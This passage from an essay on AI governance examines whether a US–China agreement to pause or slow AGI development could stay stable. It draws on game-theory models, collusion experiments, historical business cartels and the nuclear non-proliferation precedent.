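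The repeated version allows AGI to arrive at random in any round and end the game. If one country accelerates, the other does the same from the next round on. Abraham and colleagues include the profits that each route earns before AGI arrives. If those profits are the same on both routes, their condition for restraint simplifies to

c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B),

where p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. In the example with a cost of 1, restraint fails in the single-shot game but holds in the repeated one if AGI has less than a 50 percent chance of arriving each round. The cheat gets only one round's head start, and AGI will probably not arrive in time for it to matter. Higher interim profits from mutual restraint than from mutual racing make cooperation easier to sustain, while a large profit from accelerating alone makes it harder.

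As AGI comes closer, p falls and the repeated game becomes more like the single-shot one. Abraham and colleagues keep p constant but note that it may change as knowledge accumulates. Their agreement, like Gan's, would then be hardest to keep when AGI was close, which is when it would matter most.

The RAND model is only partly comparable to a two-member club, because neither country in it can stop AGI from arriving. Restraint in the model means developing AGI more slowly and carefully, so the model fits an agreement to limit the pace of development better than an agreement to pause.

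### Agreements enforced by chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider an agreement that relies on AI chips with secure processors. Each processor could prove what its chip had been used for, or block forbidden uses.

They set the value of mutual compliance at 1 and the value of both losing the race and catastrophe at 0. U is the value of winning, D is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first country to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. The agreement is stable if

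U × (1 − D) × q < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that U might be at most 1.5 and D at least 10 percent. Cheating is then worthwhile only if q exceeds 74 percent. They think fast detection would keep q below that, because the other country could respond before the cheater gained much of a lead. The result depends heavily on U, the value of winning. If U is 2, the threshold falls to 56 percent. Gan's payoffs are closer to this case, since survival with full control is worth 5 and mutual restraint 2.5.

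If D is high enough, the agreement is stable even when the side that cheats is certain to win. The paper gives the threshold as D > 1/U, but its own inequality implies D > 1 − 1/U. When U is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33 percent rather than 67 percent, so the argument is stronger than the paper suggests.

Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe also makes the agreement look more stable than it probably is. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74 percent threshold would fall to 68 percent.

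Chips that only report violations and chips that prevent them fail in different ways. With reporting, both countries keep computing power that they can redirect immediately, so q stays near one half, but the race that follows a violation could be very fast. With prevention, a country that finds a way around the controls can advance while its rival's chips are still restricted, which raises q. A software flaw would be especially dangerous because it might let the cheating country unlock many chips at once. A government could therefore reasonably prefer chips that only report violations, even though they are the weaker control.

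The same inequality applies to the decision to sign the agreement. At the suggested values, a leading country with an 80 percent chance of winning would refuse, but it would sign if it thought the chance of catastrophe exceeded 17 percent. The lagging country could also offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leading country.

### Knowing how close the rival is

Monitoring shows each country whether the other is cheating and how far its AI development has progressed. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that knowing a rival's progress can make a race either safer or more dangerous. In their model, two states divide their effort between safety and speed. The winner deploys the technology, and the more safety it gave up, the greater the risk of disaster for both.

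States that discover they are close in capability both cut safety to get ahead, whereas if they are far apart, the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader can be careful. The effect is strongest when the faster state is certain to win. If complete safety lowers performance by one unit and losing to the rival destroys 90 percent of the prize's value, the risk of disaster is zero at a capability gap of 0.9 or more, 50 percent at a gap of 0.45, and 90 percent at a gap of 0.09.

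When luck plays a large part in who wins, a state gains less by cutting safety, and knowing the rival's position reduces the average risk. In one example, making positions public increases the risk only once a performance lead of 0.1 gives the state ahead about a 65 percent chance of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of not knowing a rival's progress with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their production of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing it was far behind, hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The space race shows that knowing a rival's progress can also be dangerous. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States sped up its satellite programme.

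The states in this model cannot make an agreement, so it applies mainly to what happens if one collapses. Two closely matched countries that had spent years inspecting each other would know exactly how close they were, and might race more recklessly than if they had never signed. That prospect would make both more reluctant to break the agreement. It could also make either country reluctant to retaliate if the other cheated, which is the problem Gan finds at high levels of danger.

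### More than two states

Nobody appears to have solved a model of an AI agreement among three or more states. Abraham and colleagues leave games with more than two players to future work, and Stafford and Trager's technology-sharing deal also has two parties. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* justifies modeling only two states on the grounds that computing power and talent are concentrated. They are concentrated now, but a long pause would give other countries time to change that.

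Two papers give partial results for companies. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) allows for any number of laboratories and suggests that violations are easier to observe when there are few laboratories. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show that when two firms can immediately see each other stop, neither develops past a certain level of danger. They say the argument extends to any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows that the others will see it and have reason to stop in turn, until the last one also prefers to stop. This can fail when detection is slow, even with only two firms.

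Gan's formulas give a rough estimate of the effect of admitting a third country as an equal member, though Gan does not make this calculation. Suppose three countries share control equally, and the risks and each country's monitoring costs stay the same. Cooperation is then worth 1.9 to each member and racing 0.6, while a successful breakout is still worth 3.2. The critical window rises to 14.4 months, longer than the 12 available at the start, so the agreement could not begin. Halving the cost of monitoring would reduce the critical window to 7.2 months. But a member that discovered a breakout would get 0.6 whether it raced or waited, so a potential cheat might reasonably bet that this member would wait.

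## Laboratory experiments on collusion

Gan's formulas suggest that a third equal member would make an AI agreement much harder to sustain. Nobody has tested this on governments, but economists have tested similar predictions for decades by paying people, mostly students, to play the games. The players choose a price, a quantity or whether to cooperate, see the result, and play again with the same partners. In many experiments, a random draw after each round decides whether the game continues. The chance that it continues serves as the discount factor, so a 90 percent chance corresponds to a discount factor of 0.9.

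### Pairs and larger groups

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) ran experimental markets in which two to five firms chose quantities without communicating. They concluded that "two are few and four are many". *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) interprets this to mean that more than three firms are unlikely to collude without communicating.

Earlier studies left it unclear whether three firms behave more like two or like four. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, pooled the published experiments and ran two of their own with 368 participants. Tacit collusion fell when the number of firms rose from two to three, and fell again from three to four.

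The number of firms may itself have little effect on collusion. In an ordinary quantity game, adding firms also changes what each gains by colluding and by cheating. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, measured these incentives with an index that divides the gain from collusion by the extra gain from cheating on it. In the standard game the index is 0.89 for two firms and 0.64 for four. They then made each firm's profit depend on its rivals' average output instead of their total output, which kept the index at 0.64 for two, three and four firms. The two games had 360 participants in total. The standard game reproduced the usual effect of the number of firms, but in the adjusted game average output and profit did not depend on it. Pairs did vary more than larger groups, with more choices that looked collusive and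 more that looked fiercely competitive.

In the AI game, the same index is (C − R)/(T − C) = 1.5/0.7, or about 2.1. On the assumptions used earlier, the index would fall to 1.0 if a third country joined as an equal. The experiments therefore support the prediction that a third equal member weakens the club, but mainly because it shrinks each member's share. A third member that brought enough extra benefit to offset the smaller shares might not weaken the club.

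### What talking adds

Firms in most of these experiments could not communicate, whereas governments can negotiate openly. Fonseca and Normann tested how much difference this makes with 168 students. Each firm named a price of up to 100, and the firm with the lowest price served the whole market and had no production costs. The groups first played at least 20 rounds without communicating, then at least 20 more in which they could exchange typed messages for a minute before each round. After the twentieth round of each phase, the chance of another round was 5/6.

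| Firms | Discount factor needed for collusion | Average price in silence | Average price with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Theory predicted the results poorly both with and without communication. Groups of four firms that couldn't talk almost never sustained a high price, although in theory they could have. Groups of eight that could talk kept a fairly high average price that theory says they could not sustain, though it was falling over time. Prices rose in all 24 markets once the firms could talk. Talking can't change the incentive to cheat, since nobody can enforce a promise, but it can help players settle on the same plan.

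The effect of group size is less clear when players can talk. In a similar experiment where firms chose quantities instead of prices, *Why factors facilitating collusion may not predict cartel occurrence* found no significant difference between groups of two, four and six firms that could talk. Coordinating an AI agreement with several members may therefore be less hopeless than the experiments without communication suggest.

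Collusion also depends on how firms communicate. *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* compared free written discussion with non-binding price announcements. Announcements helped firms reach a high price only when there were just two firms and they were similar. The US and China differ in chips and capability, so parallel public statements would probably be a poor substitute for detailed negotiation.

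The benefits of talking can last after the talking stops. Fonseca and Normann let some groups of four talk first and then cut them off. These groups averaged 89.0 while they could talk and 67.0 afterwards, compared with 6.0 for groups of four that had never talked. Crede found that this kind of silent collusion is closely related to how well the earlier cartel had worked, and that it disappears when the experimenter matches the players with strangers. A club might therefore survive a breakdown in diplomatic contact if it had already worked well for some time. A change of leaders could be more damaging, though a new president inherits officials and records, unlike a new player in a laboratory.

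Talking did much less to repair a broken agreement. Pairs that charged the maximum price of 100 charged it again in the next round 92 percent of the time. Once their price had dropped below 99, they returned to 100 in the next round only 19 percent of the time, even though they had a minute to discuss it. If an AI race were equally hard to stop, restraint would be worth 22.9 in the earlier example with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each round. That is slightly less than if racing always stopped after two rounds, and still enough to deter cheating.

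Fonseca and Normann cite an experiment by Cooper and Kühn in which price agreements were even more common when players could renegotiate. This result gives little support to Farrell and Maskin's worry that renegotiation invites cheating.

### How the future and the temptation affect cooperation

The largest body of evidence comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people in 15 studies where players could see each other's past moves. Cooperation rose with the chance of another round and fell as the temptation to cheat grew, as Friedman's condition predicts.

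But players had to learn this. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how often players would cooperate in the first round of each new game.

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

In their first game, people responded only weakly to the prospect of future rounds. The United States and China would be playing this game for the first time, so the first column is probably the better guide. Their history in other areas may still matter. In the laboratory, players whose last partner had opened by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to open by cooperating with their next partner, who was usually a different person.

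In experiments, Friedman's condition was closer to a minimum requirement for cooperation than a prediction of it. By the seventh game, 14 percent of players opened with cooperation when the condition was not met, and 49 percent when it was. In one experiment that met it, 86 percent cooperated, but in another with the same 7/8 chance of another round, only about a third did. The temptation to cheat was slightly larger in the second experiment, but the main difference was that a player who cooperated while the other cheated lost about ten times as much.

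That loss, R − S in the AI game, doesn't appear in Friedman's condition, but it matters because players are unsure what their partner will do. Dal Bó and Fréchette account for this by asking how confident a player must be that the partner will start by cooperating and continue unless betrayed, before cooperation is worth trying. Cooperation was high only when the required confidence was very low. With the usual AI payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, it is just 3 percent, which suggests that experienced players would cooperate in the AI game.

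In experiments with a known last round, people often cooperate early, contrary to the theory that cooperation should unravel from the end, but cooperation then collapses as the end approaches. For a pause with a scheduled restart, this supports both Fearon's view that a fixed date need not prevent an agreement and the fear that members would cheat in the final months.

### When players cannot be sure who cheated

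Green and Porter showed that a cartel with noisy evidence must sometimes punish members it knows to be innocent. In the laboratory, most people are more patient. In Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), 384 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a computer sometimes reversed a player's choice, and the partner saw only the altered choice. With the most generous payoffs, players cooperated 78 percent of the time when there were no errors and 82 percent when the computer reversed one choice in 16, so small amounts of noise did no measurable harm. Cooperation fell to 59 percent when the computer reversed one choice in eight. According to FORRT, a project that tracks replications, Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016.

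Players responded to the errors by waiting for more evidence before they punished. In games with the higher error rate where theory allowed cooperation, they cooperated in 63 to 77 percent of the rounds right after a partner's first apparent betrayal, compared with 13 to 42 percent in comparable games without errors. Many of the most common strategies were to punish only after two or three bad signals. A second bad signal makes the evidence much stronger, because an honest partner has a one in eight chance of appearing to cheat once but only a one in 64 chance of appearing to cheat twice in a row, while a partner who cheats both times produces two bad signals 77 percent of the time. Waiting also fits the theoretical case for acting only on strong evidence. In AI, though, the second signal may arrive after the time to respond has passed.

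Evidence that only one side can see should damage cooperation even more. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) tested this with 206 people, in games with a 90 percent chance of another round after each one. Some players saw their partner's choice exactly. Others saw signals that were wrong 10 percent of the time. These signals were either public, so both players saw all of them, or private, so each player saw only the signal about the other. Once players had some experience, 65 percent cooperated in the first round when they saw choices exactly, 73 percent when the signals were public and 61 percent when they were private. Over all rounds, the cooperation rates were 46, 58 and 46 percent.

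Theorists had expected private signals to be a serious obstacle to cooperation, since cooperating with them requires very complex strategies. In the version published in 2019, Aoyagi and colleagues explain that players reduced the harm from noise by becoming more lenient. But players with private signals were less forgiving than those with public ones, so cooperation was harder to restore after it broke down. This gives some support to a joint inspection body whose findings both governments see.

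Leniency also has limits. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment by Matsushima and Toyama in which private signals were right either 90 or 60 percent of the time. Players cooperated in the opening round 78 percent of the time with the accurate signals and 44 percent with the poor ones, and the lower rate is about what one would expect if they met only once. Gan's agreement relies on monitoring that would catch only about a third of breakouts in time, although Gan also assumes no false alarms. People who had to act on evidence that weak might not cooperate much, even where the formula implies they should.

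### Newcomers and unequal partners

Experiments give some support to starting with two members and adding others later. *Entry in Collusive Markets* compared groups that started small and then added newcomers with groups that were large from the start. Collusion was easier to sustain in the groups that had grown, where everyone knew that the newcomer had learned the group's history before joining. The proposed explanation is that small groups coordinate more easily, and newcomers then copy the established behaviour. This favours Kokotajlo's sequence, in which two countries make a deal and others join later. It also suggests that the two countries should have the agreement working well before others join, because newcomers could just as easily copy uncooperative behaviour.

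The experimenters decided when newcomers entered, so the experiment didn't test whether existing members could have kept them out. It also didn't test Vasconcelos's prediction that members who can speed up or delay entry will cheat before newcomers enter.

Cracau and Sadrieh (2019), in *The Divergent Effects of Long-Term and Short-Term Entry Investments on Multimarket Cartels*, studied two firms that each had a home market and could enter the other's. The firms mostly stayed in their home markets, especially when each entry carried a short-term cost. Surprisingly, they entered more often when entry required a long-term investment. If governments behave similarly, a member that had built a large reserve of computing power to deter outsiders might be more inclined to use it against its partner.

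Inequality between the members seems to make it harder for them to cooperate without talking. Davies and Olczak (2008) found that European merger regulators, in practice, treated only fairly equal pairs of firms as likely to collude this way, and that laboratory results were broadly similar. Gan's model suggests the opposite, because a clear gap between the countries lengthens the response window. Both can be true, since a gap can make cheating easier to answer but acceptable terms harder to find. Fernández Domingos and Han's tentative finding about players who fall behind in an AI race also suggests that inequality makes restraint harder.

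### Losing seven cents

Participants earned an average of about £14 in Fonseca and Normann's experiment, $22 in Fudenberg and colleagues' and $33 in Aoyagi and colleagues'. In Fudenberg and colleagues' games, a player who cooperated while the partner defected lost about seven cents, and would probably meet the same partner again in the next round. The players' choices could not lead to a permanent victory for one side or the destruction of both.

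The 3 percent confidence needed in the AI game is based on a betrayed member losing 0.4 in one round and then racing on equal terms. If defeat were irreversible, so that the betrayed member instead received nothing in any later round, and nothing else changed, restraint would be worthwhile only for a member at least 42 percent confident in its partner. A permanent prize for the cheat would raise the figure further. The experiments with large losses from cooperating alone, where most people defected, may therefore be a better guide to AI than the ones with high cooperation.

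Students also decide alone and quickly. Fudenberg and colleagues' players took 1.3 seconds on average to decide, and they had no legislature to persuade, no generals or companies to overrule, and no election that might replace them partway through. The experimenter also gave both sides the same payoff table, whereas American and Chinese leaders would have to estimate the dangers of AI for themselves and guess what the other side believed.

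## The record of business cartels

Managers who run real cartels have more at stake than students in laboratory experiments. They risk their companies' profits and sometimes prison, and they answer to superiors. Many have still kept an agreement going for years.

Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The average cartel lasted 8.1 years and the median 7, with a standard deviation of 5.8 years. The shortest lasted about a year and the longest 29.

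Older samples vary just as much. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) surveys studies in which cartels lasted between 3.7 and 10 years on average. Many collapsed within a year, while some lasted for decades. The 3.7-year average comes from cartels of the 1920s and 1930s and is probably too low, because it leaves out those still running when the Second World War began. With them included, the average is 8.3 years. The 10-year average is for Japanese export cartels, which had their government's active support.

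It is also hard to say when a cartel has ended. Copper producers formed five cartels between 1888 and 1968. A researcher who treats every price war as a collapse will count several short cartels where Green and Porter might see a single long one.

### The cartels nobody caught

Convicted cartels are not a representative sample of all cartels. Many short-lived ones probably disappear before the authorities notice them, which makes the average duration in the sample too long. It is also pushed down, because prosecutors can date a cartel only from the first evidence they find and because a conviction ends some cartels that would have continued. The sample also leaves out the best-hidden cartels, and nobody knows how long those last.

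The sample also changes with the law. The United States expanded its amnesty programme in 1993, offering amnesty to the first member that confessed, and prosecutions of international cartels rose sharply after 1995. Cartels that broke up after 1998 had lasted longer than those that broke up between 1995 and 1998. One explanation is that tougher enforcement broke up the weakest cartels first, so the ones the authorities found later were more stable.

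Studies of legal cartels avoid some of these problems but have others. In the individual histories covered by the 2006 survey, cartels lasted 14 years on average, though the median was only 6. The average is high partly because scholars tend to choose industries with a long or eventful history of collusion.

### What ends them

Levenstein and Suslow identified the main cause of each breakup in their sample of 81.

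| Cause of breakup | Cartels | Share | Average duration (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust action without a voluntary confession | 49 | 60% | 7.8 |
| A member's confession in return for amnesty | 17 | 21% | 10.3 |
| Growth of outside producers | 7 | 9% | 6.4 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7% | 7.7 |
| Unknown | 2 | 2% | 4.5 |

Cheating was much more common than these figures suggest. Many cartels put up with it for years without collapsing.

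Entry probably did more damage than the table shows, because some members confessed only after outsiders had made the cartel worthless. Rhône-Poulenc, a French chemical company facing charges over vitamins, gave evidence about a second cartel, in the feed additive methionine. Monsanto had refused to join that cartel and was expanding, so the cartel no longer had much effect on prices. Rhône-Poulenc did not mention a third cartel, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the whole world market.

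No prosecutor has authority over the United States and China, so the 30 breakups due to amnesty, entry or cheating are a better guide to an AI agreement. They occurred over 654 cartel-years, a rate of 4.6 percent a year. At that rate, a pause like Plan A's would have a 79 percent chance of lasting its full five years. This estimate is probably too optimistic, since the sample misses many cartels that failed early.

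Levenstein and Suslow also estimated which features were associated with these breakups. A third of the cartels had agreed in advance how to compensate members when sales differed from quotas. In the vitamin A cartel, for example, a firm that ended the year well over its quota had to buy vitamins from the others. Cartels with such a scheme were 86 percent less likely to break up in a given year, other things equal. Cartels that retaliated against cheats were about four times as likely to break up. Retaliation may not have caused the breakups, since cartels retaliate when they are already in trouble. The pattern still favours compensation, such as transfers of computing power, over renewed racing.

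A cartel was also about three times as likely to break up when one member earned too little to cover its interest payments. Such a firm needs money now and may not survive to earn later profits. A government that expects to lose power soon has a similarly short time horizon.

The number of members made no measurable difference in this study or in earlier comparisons. This seems to contradict the laboratory experiments, possibly because firms choose whether to form a cartel, and large groups may try only where they have help. Many of the large cartels relied on a trade association, and cartels with an active one were 78 percent less likely to break up on their own. A two-member agreement therefore has less of an advantage in the cartel record than in the experiments.

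The evidence on whether excluding outsiders helps cartels last is weaker. About a third of the cartels tried to exclude outsiders by refusing to license technology, buying up rivals or starting price wars against them. Levenstein and Suslow's estimates suggest that these cartels had about twice the risk of breaking up, although their text says the risk was somewhat lower. Most of the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no effect. Cartels fight outsiders mainly when outsiders already threaten them, so even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret.

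### Railways and sugar

The most studied cartel in economics is the Joint Executive Committee, a group of American railroads that fixed freight rates in the 1880s. *A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter 1983) used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether changes in demand and costs alone could explain the cartel's prices, or whether the railroads also switched between cooperating and competing. It found that they did switch, and that they spent about 28 percent of the weeks in price wars.

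That fits Green and Porter's theory that cartels fight price wars to deter cheating, but doesn't prove it. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2022), Porter had not shown that the wars followed suspicious drops in demand. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, looked for the causes of the wars and found some support for the theory. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, traced the breakdowns to unexpected shocks in commodity markets rather than regular demand cycles. This also fits the theory, because members can allow for a slump they expect. In an AI agreement, the equivalent would be a surprise that cheating might explain, such as an unannounced jump in one country's electricity use.

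*The JEC Revisited* compares the railroads with the express delivery companies of the same period, whose cartel had no breakdowns, and suggests that the railroads' heavy debts also made them less reliable partners. The railroads faced outside competition from ships on the Great Lakes, except when ice closed the lakes. *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* (Lobato and Walsh, 1994) found that the approach of the lakes' reopening helped to explain cuts in the cartel's official rate, as did the entry of new firms. The railroads were thus giving up part of their gains before the competition arrived. An AI club might similarly have to raise its ceiling before an outsider reached it.

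Sugar refiners dealt with suspicion differently. The Sugar Institute, an American trade association, made its members trade on standard terms so that secret discounts would be easy to spot. It never fixed prices or quotas. Genesove and Mullin, in *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, studied detailed notes of its weekly meetings. Refiners used the meetings to interpret the rules, to explain actions that others might mistake for cheating, and to decide whether anyone had cheated. Some refiners did cheat, but the others retaliated only mildly. According to Levenstein and Suslow, refiners also kept finding new ways to cheat, and the Institute kept adding restrictions in response.

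Trigger-price models leave out these discussions. In Green and Porter's model, firms respond to a low price with a price war, whereas the sugar refiners could first ask what had happened. The United States and China could hold similar meetings, where one side could explain a new data centre before the other treated it as a breakout. But the refiners could wait a week for an explanation and check it against what customers told them, while a government with a short response window might have neither the time nor the evidence to do this.

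### The vitamin C cartel

In the 1990s the Swiss drug company Roche and 20 other firms ran cartels in 16 vitamin markets. Ten lasted until prosecutors closed in on them in 1999, and six collapsed in 1994 or 1995. *Measuring the Incentive to Collude* (Igami and Sugaya, 2021) uses court records and company data to explain why the vitamin C cartel collapsed early.

Roche, Takeda, E. Merck and BASF ran the vitamin C cartel. In January 1991 they began restricting output, dividing sales according to their 1990 market shares. They met every three months to compare sales figures and check them against government trade statistics. Each firm made the vitamin in only one or two plants, usually in its home country, so a country's exports revealed much of what its producer was selling. Prices rose by more than 30 percent while costs barely changed.

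Chinese researchers had meanwhile patented a cheaper production method that also worked on a smaller scale. The Chinese state limited exports during the 1980s, but in the 1990s it encouraged state firms to expand and private ones to enter. Output jumped in 1992, when the war in Bosnia disrupted supplies from Eastern Europe, and more than 20 Chinese firms had entered by 1995. The cartel still assumed that outside supply would stop growing when it set its quotas for 1995.

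Igami and Sugaya estimated what each cartel member would earn by keeping to its quota, and by exceeding it for three months and then facing open competition. They assumed a discount factor of 0.8 a year. Roche at first had the most to gain from staying in the cartel, but by 1995 they estimated that it would earn more by exceeding its quota. The cartel's last recorded meeting was in August of that year.

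The estimates also show what might have happened if conditions had changed differently after 1994.

| Outside supply after 1994 | Demand after 1994 | Roche's incentive to stay in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops growing | Holds up | Positive, and stronger than in 1991 |
| Grows as it did | Holds up | Positive, and stronger than in 1991 |
| Stops growing | Weakens as it did | Positive, but only about as strong as in 1994 |
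| Grows as it did | Weakens as it did | Negative |

Neither change alone was enough to break the cartel in this model. But all four scenarios include the Chinese expansion of 1992 to 1994, so they understate the outsiders' total effect. Outside supply also matters more in alternative versions of the model, where Chinese producers respond to the world price.

The predicted timing of the collapse is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on the discount factor. A value below 0.8 makes the cartel unstable almost from the beginning, and a value above 0.8 makes it more stable throughout. But a value of 0.8 also correctly implies that the cartels in vitamins A and E and beta carotene, which faced little outside competition, would last until 1999.

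Roche, the strongest member of the vitamin C cartel, had the most reason to leave. It produced vitamin C for $3 to $5 a kilogram less than its partners, when the price was between $9 and $18. As outsiders took more of the market, open competition would have given Roche a growing share of what remained, but its quota was fixed. According to Igami and Sugaya, the cartel would never have become unstable if its members' costs had been equal. In the bottled-water market, suppose one firm produces for nothing and the other pays $30 a bottle. In open competition, the cheaper firm sells 71 percent of their combined output. If an outsider sells 40 bottles whatever the price, that share rises to 85 percent. The leading member of an AI club might likewise leave first, if it thought it could stay ahead of the newcomers and its partner could not.

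The cartel had no good way to respond. A price low enough to hold back the Chinese producers would have made the cartel pointless. A larger quota for Roche could have kept it in the cartel, but the three European firms resisted renegotiating the shares because they feared the bargaining would never end. Admitting more than 20 new firms was hardly practical either. An AI club might face only one or two capable outsiders, and could negotiate with them more easily.

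Two other results are relevant to an AI agreement. The cartel could not have survived if members had needed 12 months to detect cheating instead of three, while detection within one month would have helped only slightly. If the members had correctly foreseen China's growth, they would have had no incentive to start the cartel. Two governments that underestimate outside competitors might therefore sign an agreement that they later have good reason to abandon.

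As with vitamin C, Chinese exports were the main reason that the cartels in vitamins B1, B2 and B6 ended. China's share of the world B6 market rose from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993.

### Cartels that held back technology

A few cartels have limited the quality of their products, which resembles a ceiling on AI capability more than a limit on sales does. The best known is Phoebus, which the leading light-bulb manufacturers, including Osram and Philips, formed in 1924. Markus Krajewski describes it in *The Great Lightbulb Conspiracy* (2014). Members agreed that an ordinary household bulb should last 1,000 hours, although many already lasted longer. Their factories had to send samples to a Swiss laboratory, and paid fines if the bulbs lasted too long or not long enough. Average life fell from 1,800 hours in 1926 to 1,205 in the financial year 1933–34.

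Some members tried to get around the limit on bulb life by selling bulbs designed for a higher voltage, which last longer on an ordinary supply. The cartel detected this in its routine statistics. Outsiders were harder to control. Small Japanese workshops sold cheap bulbs abroad, and a Scandinavian cooperative opened its own factory in 1931. These competitors weakened Phoebus, but it survived until the Second World War. Its purpose is less clear than its reputation suggests, because a longer-lasting bulb of the same design gives less light for the same electricity. British competition authorities concluded in 1951 that a limit on bulb life could be reasonable.

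In a similar case, the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association in January 1969, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay pollution controls. The companies had agreed to share their patents royalty-free, so none could gain much by inventing a better device. The government also alleged that they had agreed to install new devices only on a common date, a promise anyone could check by looking at the cars.

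Outside manufacturers ended this restraint before the court case did. California law made exhaust controls compulsory once the state had approved at least two suitable devices. The carmakers said they could not be ready before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers, and the carmakers then found that they could equip their 1966 models. The lawsuit ended in 1969 with a consent decree, a court-approved settlement in which the carmakers admitted nothing, so the evidence of a conspiracy was never tested at trial.

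The German case is better established, because the companies admitted taking part. In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded from 2009 to 2014 on cleaning diesel exhaust. The cleaning system injects a fluid called AdBlue, and a larger tank lets it use more between refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges at regular technical meetings, and assured one another that none would clean exhaust much better than the law required. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

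Each of these arrangements has a possible counterpart in AI. A joint laboratory could test AI systems as the Swiss laboratory tested bulbs. Plan A's research transparency resembles the carmakers' patent agreement, because a member that must share its discoveries gains less by making them. A laboratory in a third country could show, as the independent device makers did, that something the members had called impossible or unsafe was available.

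However, restraint was much easier to check in these industries than it would be with AI. A firm could profit from a longer-lasting bulb or a cleaner car only by selling it, and its rivals could buy one and test it. A government could use a forbidden AI system in secret, for weapons design or further AI research, without releasing it. These cases show that rivals can hold back a technology for years when everyone can see the product, but they offer much less reassurance that neither side would break an AI agreement in secret.

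### Competing on what the agreement leaves out

Firms that stop competing in one way often compete harder in another. Economists call this semi-collusion. In *Disadvantageous Semicollusion* (1994), Chaim Fershtman and Neil Gandal studied firms that compete in investments such as capacity or research, then cooperate in selling their products. Each firm invests more to claim a larger share of the cartel's profit. The extra spending can leave all the firms worse off than if they had never colluded.

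Suppose the two bottled-water firms together earn $3,600 a round from their agreement and divide it in proportion to what each has spent on bottling equipment, which has no other use. Each firm then does best by spending $900, which leaves it $900 of its $1,800 share. Without the agreement, neither firm would have had a reason to buy the equipment, and each would have earned $1,600.

Norwegian cement producers shared out domestic sales according to capacity, and they built more capacity than the home market needed. Their joint sales agency exported the surplus, which protected the price at home.

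The United States and China would have the same incentive to build chips during a pause in frontier AI. A larger stock of chips would give a country more bargaining power under the agreement and a better position if racing resumed. Gan's model takes the growth of computing power as given, but semi-collusion suggests that a pause could speed it up, because money that would have gone into training frontier systems would go into data centres instead. The response window would then shrink faster. The two countries might also compete harder in robotics, in military uses of permitted AI, or in research on getting more out of each chip.

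The two countries could extend the agreement to these areas, as the sugar refiners did when members found new ways to cheat. But each new limit would need its own inspections, and inspecting research methods or military software would expose far more than counting chips. Removing some of the reward for building would be less burdensome. If the agreement fixed each country's share of the benefits in advance, instead of tying it to the number of chips each had installed, neither could gain a larger share by building more. Each would still want chips in case the agreement failed, so a lasting pause would probably need a limit on chips as well.

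## The nuclear precedent of superpower collusion

While the United States and the Soviet Union aimed thousands of nuclear weapons at each other, they worked together to stop other countries from building their own. Their main tool was the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). States that join without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let inspectors check their civilian nuclear sites. In return, they get help with nuclear energy, and the nuclear states promise to pursue disarmament.

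President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Knox and Squassoni (2021) write that most observers give the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty a pivotal role in limiting the spread.

A two-member AI club would have to restrain its own members as well as keep others out, and the nuclear precedent covers only the second task. The superpowers tried to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons but kept building their own, and their later limits on missiles still left each able to destroy the other. They also started too late to keep the club to two members. As *The Nuclear Club* explains, official membership closed on New Year's Day 1967, by which time Britain, France and China already had nuclear weapons.

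### Why two enemies colluded

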